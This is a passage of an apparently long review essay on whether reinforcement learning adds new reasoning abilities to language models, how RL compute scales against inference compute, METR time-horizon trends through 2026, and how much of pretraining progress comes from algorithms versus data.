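| Benchmark | Base, fewest attempts | Trained, fewest attempts | Base, most attempts | Trained, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
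| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so the base model's lead in 2024 and its deficit in 2025 are two problems each. The perfect score on GPQA-Diamond means very little, because each question has four options and sixteen blind guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The result on BoxNet, a planning task, stands out because the trained model leads by 17 points even with the most attempts. The base model was weakest on BoxNet, and training had not included that kind of task.

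### Problems gained and problems lost

To find out whether training makes any previously unsolvable problem solvable, researchers have to follow individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them throughout ordinary RLVR training. ("Overtraining" has a different meaning here than it does in pretraining.) A fair number became solvable, but as training went on, the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the average did not show the gain, as in the example with three problems.

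The researchers then sorted training problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and trained on one group at a time. Training on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training on groups with more successes could lower it, and easier groups tended to lower it more. The loss of coverage therefore seems to come largely from training on problems the model can already solve, which developers can avoid.

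Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found a similar imbalance across several trained models, which had stopped solving more questions than they had started solving. Some of the models also became less predictable from token to token while their final answers became more alike, so more varied wording doesn't prove that a model is trying more approaches.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. The best-known test of this is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one field and ended before the model had properly begun to explore. The team trained for longer and on several fields, and reported lasting gains in pass@k and kinds of solution the base model had not produced. The gains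 were most striking on synthetic puzzles that the base model did badly on.

ProRL did not establish that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. A model may have had a small chance of producing a solution before the training, even if the solution never appeared in a few hundred attempts. The ProRL team acknowledged that coverage, measured by pass@k, could also shrink. Four of its members, including Liu, later worked on *The Invisible Leash*.

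### How simple skills combine

Training can make a model much more likely to solve a problem without teaching it any new facts or methods. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the arithmetic in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵ = 0.0024, and it would most likely fail in all of 128 attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance rises to 0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about one success in six attempts.

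They tested this with invented calculations that a model could not have memorised. In one system, the model combines two strings of letters by adding their alphabet positions letter by letter, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single-step problems, and tested them on 800 problems of two to five steps.

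Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. They had practised only one-step problems, so they cannot have memorised the solutions. The success rate on a whole problem also closely matched the product of the success rates on its steps, as the explanation requires.

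Here too, training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously mastered, while Qwen lost little. Wang and colleagues point out that the training maximises the average reward, so it can improve a common skill while weakening a rare one.

By the standard of Yue and colleagues, this may not be a new ability, because a model with a success rate of 0.0024 would find a solution in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. But for long tasks, a big enough gain in reliability amounts to a new ability. If a problem had 20 steps and the base model got each one right 30% of the time, it would need about 29 billion attempts on average for one success. If training raised the rate for each step to 95%, the model would solve the problem 36% of the time. Finding the base model's solution by sampling would be impractical, so it would be odd to say that the base model could already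 solve the problem.

### Chess models trained from scratch

Nobody outside the companies that built Qwen and Llama knows exactly what data the models were pretrained on. This weakens all these experiments except those that used invented calculations, so several teams have trained small models from scratch.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. Next, they fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, so the chain of thought consisted of chess moves and no words. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if the model found every move of the solution. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning,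 and summed up the results in a formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. f(L) is the expected score when C_RL equals a reference amount, C_ref, and g(N, D) is how much each further tenfold increase in C_RL adds to that score.

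Pretraining improved both parts of the formula. Models with a lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.93 to −0.99, and models that had seen more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase. The best division of the budget also changed as the budget grew, with the share for reinforcement learning rising from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

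These results are for a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the larger models hardly gained from reinforcement learning and sometimes got slightly worse, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. This agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues also examined how training changed the probability of each move. If training only sharpened the model's preferences, it would act roughly like raising every probability to some power and rescaling. With a power of 2, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would go to 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move would gain, and the ranking could never change. This pattern fit the trained chess models only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened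 wrong moves more often than it did on easy puzzles.

The team describes the moves that became more likely with training as nearly absent beforehand, but its 5% threshold is generous. A move just below that threshold would appear at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time. The result shows that reinforcement learning can overturn a model's preferences, not just sharpen them, but it doesn't show that the model found moves it could never have played before.

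A smaller test suggests that the dependence on pretraining extends beyond chess. The team pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text, saving 14 versions as training went from 10 to 200 billion tokens. Again, a lower loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens predicted faster gains.

### Problems at the edge of competence

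In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems, for example about the animals in a zoo, so that they could control difficulty exactly, measured by the number of operations. (This Yue is Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon, not Yang Yue of the Tsinghua study.) They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

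On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided the training problems were just beyond what pretraining had covered. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence, where the base model fails on most attempts but succeeds on some. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations even helped with those of 15 to 20, which the base model almost never solved.

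The base model already solved nearly all of the familiar problems within 128 attempts. That left little room for improvement, so the lack of a gain on them is only limited evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't add abilities. Some of the easier benchmarks in the dispute may have the same limitation. The gain on the longer problems is harder to dismiss, and it is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

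Another experiment in the same study found that reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to a new type of story only if the model had seen enough basic examples of it in pretraining. The model saw one type of story at every level of difficulty but a second type only in problems with two operations. If these two-operation problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, later reinforcement learning on the second type did not help the model apply its skills there. If they made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems of the second type with up to 20 operations.

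### Reinforcement learning before pretraining is finished

Developers normally fine-tune a model on example solutions before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked whether this step causes some of the narrowing. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical, and tried different kinds of further training on versions saved during pretraining.

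Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in training. Applied to a version of the model trained on only 4 billion tokens, it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early versions failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual method of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning when the model had one attempt at each problem, and it did so without using worked solutions.

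Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model. When applied after fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions leaves the model little to discover, so reinforcement learning only refines what the model has copied.

An earlier study indirectly supports this explanation. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters, using different questions for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised pass@16 even after fine-tuning, from 34.5% to 45.1% for one of the smaller models. So fine-tuning need not stop a model from exploring if developers save some questions for reinforcement learning. However, for models that had not been trained on extra mathematical text, adding reinforcement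 learning could give worse results than fine-tuning alone.

But neither study allowed enough attempts to contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models often caught up only after a hundred or more. A test with 16 or 32 attempts would have missed that.

Bansal and colleagues also found a limit that matches the one in the word problems. Reinforcement learning helped the early versions much less on harder competition problems. A model four times as large scored higher before reinforcement learning but did not gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gains much larger.

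### What small models can say about the largest ones

Reinforcement learning's broad dependence on pretraining very likely holds for frontier models. It appears in chess, word problems and ordinary mathematics, and it follows from how the method works, since a model of any size that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. But the specific numbers, such as a threshold of 1% of the training text or a budget share of 32%, depend on the task and the size of the model, and we shouldn't expect them to hold for a model thousands of times larger.

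The small studies may also underestimate how much a model can discover through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps and Yue and colleagues for 450, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. A short run can make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but leaves it little time to build on newly solved problems and reach harder ones.

The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the size of the model. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. It learned from fewer examples and reached a higher level than a model with 104 billion parameters, whereas Bansal and colleagues had seen no larger gains when they went from 1 to 4 billion. Tang and colleagues report that the range of problems the model could solve grew at first, and that a long phase followed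 in which the model became more reliable within that range. They explain the growth by saying that training "unlocks dormant pathways", so they don't claim that the model acquired the new solutions from nothing.

A company with a frontier base model could settle much of this question. It would have to run the model thousands of times on new problems, both before and after reinforcement learning, and check the reasoning as well as the answers. Some of the problems should need dozens of steps. Companies seldom release such comparisons, and on the longest tasks the base model might not succeed even once in thousands of attempts.

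### When each side is right

Reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities when pretraining has covered the type of problem well, the solutions are short, and the developers keep training on problems the model often solves. These conditions held for most of the early open models and the exam questions researchers tested them on. Yue and colleagues were right about those models, but the evidence did not show that all reinforcement learning has this limit.

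Reinforcement learning adds abilities, in the sense that matters to users, when the base model knows the individual steps but cannot yet carry out enough of them in a row. For this to work, the training problems must be hard enough that most attempts fail but some succeed, and developers must replace them with harder ones as the model improves. Long programming tasks and mathematical research fit this description better than school competitions do, so the case for new abilities is probably stronger for the models of 2026 than for those of 2025.

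If a model lacks the basic pieces of an ability altogether, reinforcement learning neither adds the ability nor brings it out. So this training can replace long worked solutions, but developers still need some text that introduces each new subject, or a stronger model that can demonstrate it.

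## How far reinforcement learning and longer thinking can be scaled

To take a model from problems it can sometimes solve to much harder ones, a company has to keep increasing the compute it uses for reinforcement learning. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each increase improves the model, and on whether letting the model think for longer would achieve the same gain. Toby Ord's pessimistic estimate, based on a few charts that OpenAI published, is that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model no more than 100 times as much inference compute does.

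### How Ord reads OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's AIME score, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic but had no numbers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that each axis covered a hundredfold increase in compute, and a version that OpenAI later labelled confirms this.

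In both charts the scores rise in roughly a straight line. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the score from about 20% to 80%, which is 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning took it only from about 33% to 66%, or some 16 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for inference. If inference compute adds s points per tenfold increase, equal gains require

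s × log₁₀ I = (s/2) × log₁₀ R, and therefore I = √R

Here I is the multiple of inference compute and R is the multiple of reinforcement learning compute. Using 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute helps about as much as using 3 times as much inference compute, and 10,000 times as much helps as much as 100 times the inference compute.

Ord checked the rule against later models. OpenAI's launch chart for o3 shows scores on another version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. When OpenAI compared the two models at different answer lengths, o3 needed about a third of the tokens to match o1, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the reinforcement learning. GPT-5 matched o3 on two benchmarks with about a third of the tokens. This is weaker support because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning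 compute.

Ord's figure of 10,000 is a round number. For a rise from 20% to 80%, a straight line through the endpoints of the o1 chart gives about 4,300, and the same method gives about 7,400 for the o3 chart. An S-shaped curve is more realistic because scores cannot exceed 100%, and fitting one to the same endpoints gives about 11,000 for o1 and 4,500 for o3. Ord's estimate therefore doesn't depend much on whether the line is straight or curved.

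### Gains without longer answers

Ord also estimated how much better a reasoning model would be if it had to answer as briefly as its predecessor. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the older model was the base for the newer one. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and read off its score at the length the older model used. The difference between that score and the older model's is the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from answers up to about 30 times as long.

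| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had credited about half of the gain to training, based on a comparison of the older model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off. Even with thinking off, the newer model writes about twice as much visible reasoning as the older one, and Ord counts the effect of this extra length as longer thinking rather than training. His correction is sensible, but the result covers only one pair of models from the start of 2025, when companies had done little reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis for later generations, because a newer public model usually includes other improvements.

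### What the rule means for costs

Suppose a company has spent $100 million on pretraining and spends $300 million a year on answering users. By Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings the same gain as letting the model write 3.2 times as many tokens. The longer answers would add about $650 million a year. The cost of the reinforcement learning depends on how much the company is already doing:

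| Spending on reinforcement learning | Extra training cost | Total training cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $9 million | 1.1 |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 1.8 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 5.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | 9.2 |

Increasing spending on reinforcement learning up to $100 million is a bargain, but going on to $1 billion costs more than a year of longer answers would. With ten times as many users, longer answers would cost a company $6.5 billion a year, so even that increase would be cheap by comparison. The point at which more reinforcement learning stops being worth the money therefore depends on how much people use the model.

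Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their training costs. He thinks a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take another million-fold increase, which would multiply those costs by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, he calculates that this would require a million data centres as big as the one xAI used. This part of his argument is much rougher than the comparison of slopes, because he converts pretraining compute into inference compute using two older estimates, one of them from board games, and then converts inference compute into reinforcement learning compute.

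### Objections to the estimate

OpenAI has published such training curves only for competition mathematics. Ord argues that other companies probably do no better, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but this evidence is indirect. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the curves have the same slope for programming or scientific work.

A more basic problem is that inference compute can't replace reinforcement learning indefinitely. A model with little reasoning training eventually stops benefiting from a longer chain of thought, and more thinking then can't bring it level with a better-trained model. Ord notes that some models level off below 80%. His exchange rate therefore applies only while both curves are still rising.

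The cost of longer thinking can also fall. If GPT-5 needs a third of o3's tokens and o3 needs a third of o1's, then GPT-5 can match o1 with about a ninth of the tokens. If tokens also get cheaper, the cost of reaching any given level of performance drops quickly, even if the best available results keep getting more expensive. Whether users will pay for those results depends on the task. Someone with a $20 subscription won't pay a hundred times as much for slightly better answers, but an employer might pay hundreds of dollars for work that would take an engineer a day.

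OpenAI's charts show the slope for one training method applied to particular base models. A better training method can make the slope steeper, and so can more pretraining, as in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues.

### The S-shaped curve

The most thorough public study of such curves is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The team, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mainly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

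R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B is the efficiency term, and a larger B makes the curve steeper.

Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours:

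| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | – |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

Results up to 10,000 GPU-hours look like a straight line, which would predict 73% at 100,000. Ord presumes that the lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle of such curves. If so, his rule overestimates the gains from reinforcement learning once a model nears its ceiling on a benchmark.

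The formula predicted longer runs well. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first half, and found that the second half followed it closely. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 45,000. From three repeated runs, they estimated a margin of error of about two percentage points on the ceiling. But these forecasts extend to only two to three times the compute used to fit the curve, while Ord's argument concerns increases of a hundred or ten thousand times.

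The performance ceiling depended on the training method. In one early comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers during training, about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Many popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that led when compute was limited fell behind when more was used, so a company that chooses its method from short experiments may choose badly. Llama 4 Scout, the larger model, overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

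These results weaken Ord's forecast more than they weaken his reading of the charts. Each curve in the study is for a fixed base model and a fixed set of training problems, but a company can change both. By switching to a better model or better problems every few months, it could improve faster than any one curve would allow. The ceiling in this formula likewise applies to one model on one kind of problem, and reinforcement learning in general may have no such limit.

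### Follow-up studies from 2026

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) later applied the formula to a model that practises proving theorems, partly on problems generated during training. Leaving out up to 30% of the final data changed the estimated ceiling by only about 1%. The estimate is still in doubt because nobody can observe the true ceiling, so the study uses the fitted curve to supplement long runs.

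Shen and colleagues point out that researchers can see a curve's ceiling only after very long training. Most of their chess runs ended well before that, so they fitted a straight line instead of an S-curve. Only their 20-million-parameter models had enough data for an S-curve, and for those, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted both shapes to the same runs, and both matched well over the observed range. A good fit to an S-curve is therefore not evidence that a model is about to stop improving.

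Studies disagree somewhat about how best to use a given compute budget. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the total per update fixed, and the curves hardly changed. They suspected that differences might appear with much larger batches. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget before levelling off. Companies that keep their early settings as they scale up may therefore be wasting compute, which would make reinforcement learning look less efficient than it could be.

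### Catching up with pretraining

Even if every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning keeps producing the same improvement, companies cannot keep scaling it up as quickly as they did when it was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

Public figures suggest that companies have used up much of the room to scale up reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so a company starting from there could increase it about 27 times before the two were equal. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company had already reached that point. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably close. None of the three seems to have published a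 figure for 2026.

An equal split of compute may not be the best target. Shen and colleagues calculate from their chess results that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of total training compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The share grows with total compute, so it could be much higher for a frontier model, but nobody has tested the calculation near that scale.

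*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, cites research that training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 seven months after o1's preview and four months after its full version. If reinforcement learning compute now grows only as fast as total training compute, scaling it up should produce gains between a third and a sixth as fast as it did then. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference.

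### The slowdown that had not come by November 2026

By August 2025, there were some signs that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring only moderate gains. ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced steady progress but no very large jumps. He measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. He had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then if the increases worked very well. In November, Ord predicted that ten to a hundred times more reinforcement learning would bring another jump or two in reasoning, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

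*METR Time Horizons* made the most specific forecast. Its best guess was that growth in the length of tasks models can complete would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, and return to the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Some readers thought the slowdown had already begun, because the length of task that models complete 80% of the time had grown more slowly since o3.

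METR's report of November 2026 shows no slowdown in its main measure. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, for 2024 and 2025 | about 3.5 months | about 10 times |
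| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

Time horizons for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated at about 12 hours, but with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In January she had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that was much too low. The November report gives up to 27 hours for public models, but on new and harder tasks, so the figure is not a clean test of her forecast.

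ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The results could still be biased if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to check this.

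However, the same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the pace in 2026, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

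### Why the trend does not refute Ord

The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 now looks wrong, at least for software tasks. Ord's estimate of how much more reinforcement learning compute improves performance could still be right, because other things improved at the same time. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, and a better base model starts from a higher level and gains more from each increase in reinforcement learning. If the loss had stayed flat, as it did in 2024 and 2025, time horizons might have grown more slowly.

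AI systems also helped with the research. METR estimated that the speed of progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate and reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Faster research can produce better training methods even when the gain from extra compute is shrinking.

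Ord's prediction also allowed for one or two more jumps, so good progress in 2026 is compatible with it. 2027 will be a harder test of the catch-up argument, because companies should have little room left by then to increase reinforcement learning's share.

The trend also doesn't account for what the models cost to run. Ord expects further gains to come mostly from longer thinking, and a model that completes a 27-hour task by writing millions of tokens would fit that view. METR could test this view by also measuring horizons with a fixed inference budget per task. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months without a limit but only every 7 months with one, longer thinking would account for about half of the growth. If the two rates were the same, Ord would be wrong about where the recent gains came from. Separating the effects of reinforcement learning and pretraining would also require comparing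 models with the same base but different amounts of reinforcement learning, and only the companies can do that for their best models.

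## What made pretraining better: compute, algorithms or data

Better base models probably helped to keep up the pace of progress in 2026. A company can get a better base model by using more compute for pretraining, improving its algorithms or finding better text. The rapid fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed doesn't by itself show which of these was responsible.

### Measuring compute efficiency

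Researchers measure a better method by the compute it saves. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs only

C / f(C)

then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, a method that reaches with 10²¹ FLOP what used to take 4 × 10²¹ has a gain of 4. The gain can depend on C, which makes it hard to separate better methods from more compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show why it is hard to separate gains from algorithms and gains from compute. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It estimates from its 2025 scaling curve that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. But suppose it also tries the 2026 methods with only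 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result. The same methods are then only 2.5 times as efficient. The gain is larger in the bigger run because the new methods work better at larger scale, so the difference could be credited to either the methods or the extra compute.

Outsiders can't rerun a company's experiments, so they usually estimate how much of an improvement came from more compute and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that measured inputs don't explain. The remainder also includes the effects of anything else the researchers didn't measure, such as better data.

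### The early estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each model they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. They took the scaling law of 2022 and let each parameter and each token count for more as time passed:

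L = A/(N e^(gt))^α + B/(D e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods raise the effective number of parameters and tokens, respectively. The main version of the model omits the floor E because the data could not determine it well.

One study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3 across the interval.

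Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods brought a gain of about 22,000 times. The compute developers actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so added compute contributed more than better methods. Ho and colleagues divided the credit for lower perplexity by averaging over every order in which the contributions could be counted. Scaling received 60% to 95% of the credit, depending on which models they compared. For example, it received about 93% in the comparison between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

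The 22,000 figure is less certain than the halving time, because no model in the data set shows a gain even half that large. The method also cannot separate gains due to better text from gains due to algorithms that learn more from the same text, so the algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues report includes progress in data.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later estimated from benchmark scores that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Fine-tuning and reasoning training also raise benchmark scores, so this higher figure doesn't show that pretraining itself is improving faster.

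### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual inventions. They trained small models with one modern component replaced by an older one, and measured how much more compute each model needed. Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better datasets and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76-fold, still some 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

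They found most of the missing gain by comparing the Transformer with its predecessor at different scales. The predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. The Transformer, which dates from 2017, can look back at each earlier token directly. The team trained both designs in many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and fitted the part of the loss above the floor:

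LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

These exponents imply that when the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold (10^(0.093/0.067)) to match its performance. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows 2.4-fold without any new invention.

The better balance between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 also becomes more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP but a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They used the original constants of the 2022 scaling law, and the corrected constants would reduce the 3.7-fold gain to about 2.4-fold.

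Gains multiply, so the last column of this table divides the credit on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| The 2022 correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Combined | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the table extrapolates to a scale about 65,000 times larger. A 25% change in the difference between the two exponents can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, and another version of the same check gives an even wider range. The finding that the first two changes account for most of the gain is much more reliable, because it holds across all these variations.

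A yearly rate of progress depends on the design used for comparison. With compute growing about fourfold a year, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a Transformer with a mixture of experts becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, it stays about twice as efficient, so it shows no yearly progress. Both figures describe the same models, so a steady rate measured against an old design doesn't measure how fast researchers are developing new ideas.

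The most serious objection is that the study left out too much. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists methods in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the team did not test, including finer-grained mixtures of experts, a more compact form of attention (the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens) and a newer optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues tested no innovations from after 2023, so their results show little about how much algorithms have contributed since then. They also did no experiments on datasets.

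### Recipes crossed with datasets

Patel and Han (2026) make the most direct comparison of data and algorithms in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and an open model recipe that represented the publicly known methods of the time, including the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new data or a new recipe with old data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

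The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published their methods. The first dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Later datasets draw on scrapes of the whole web and filter them much more carefully. UltraFineWeb, for example, uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance.

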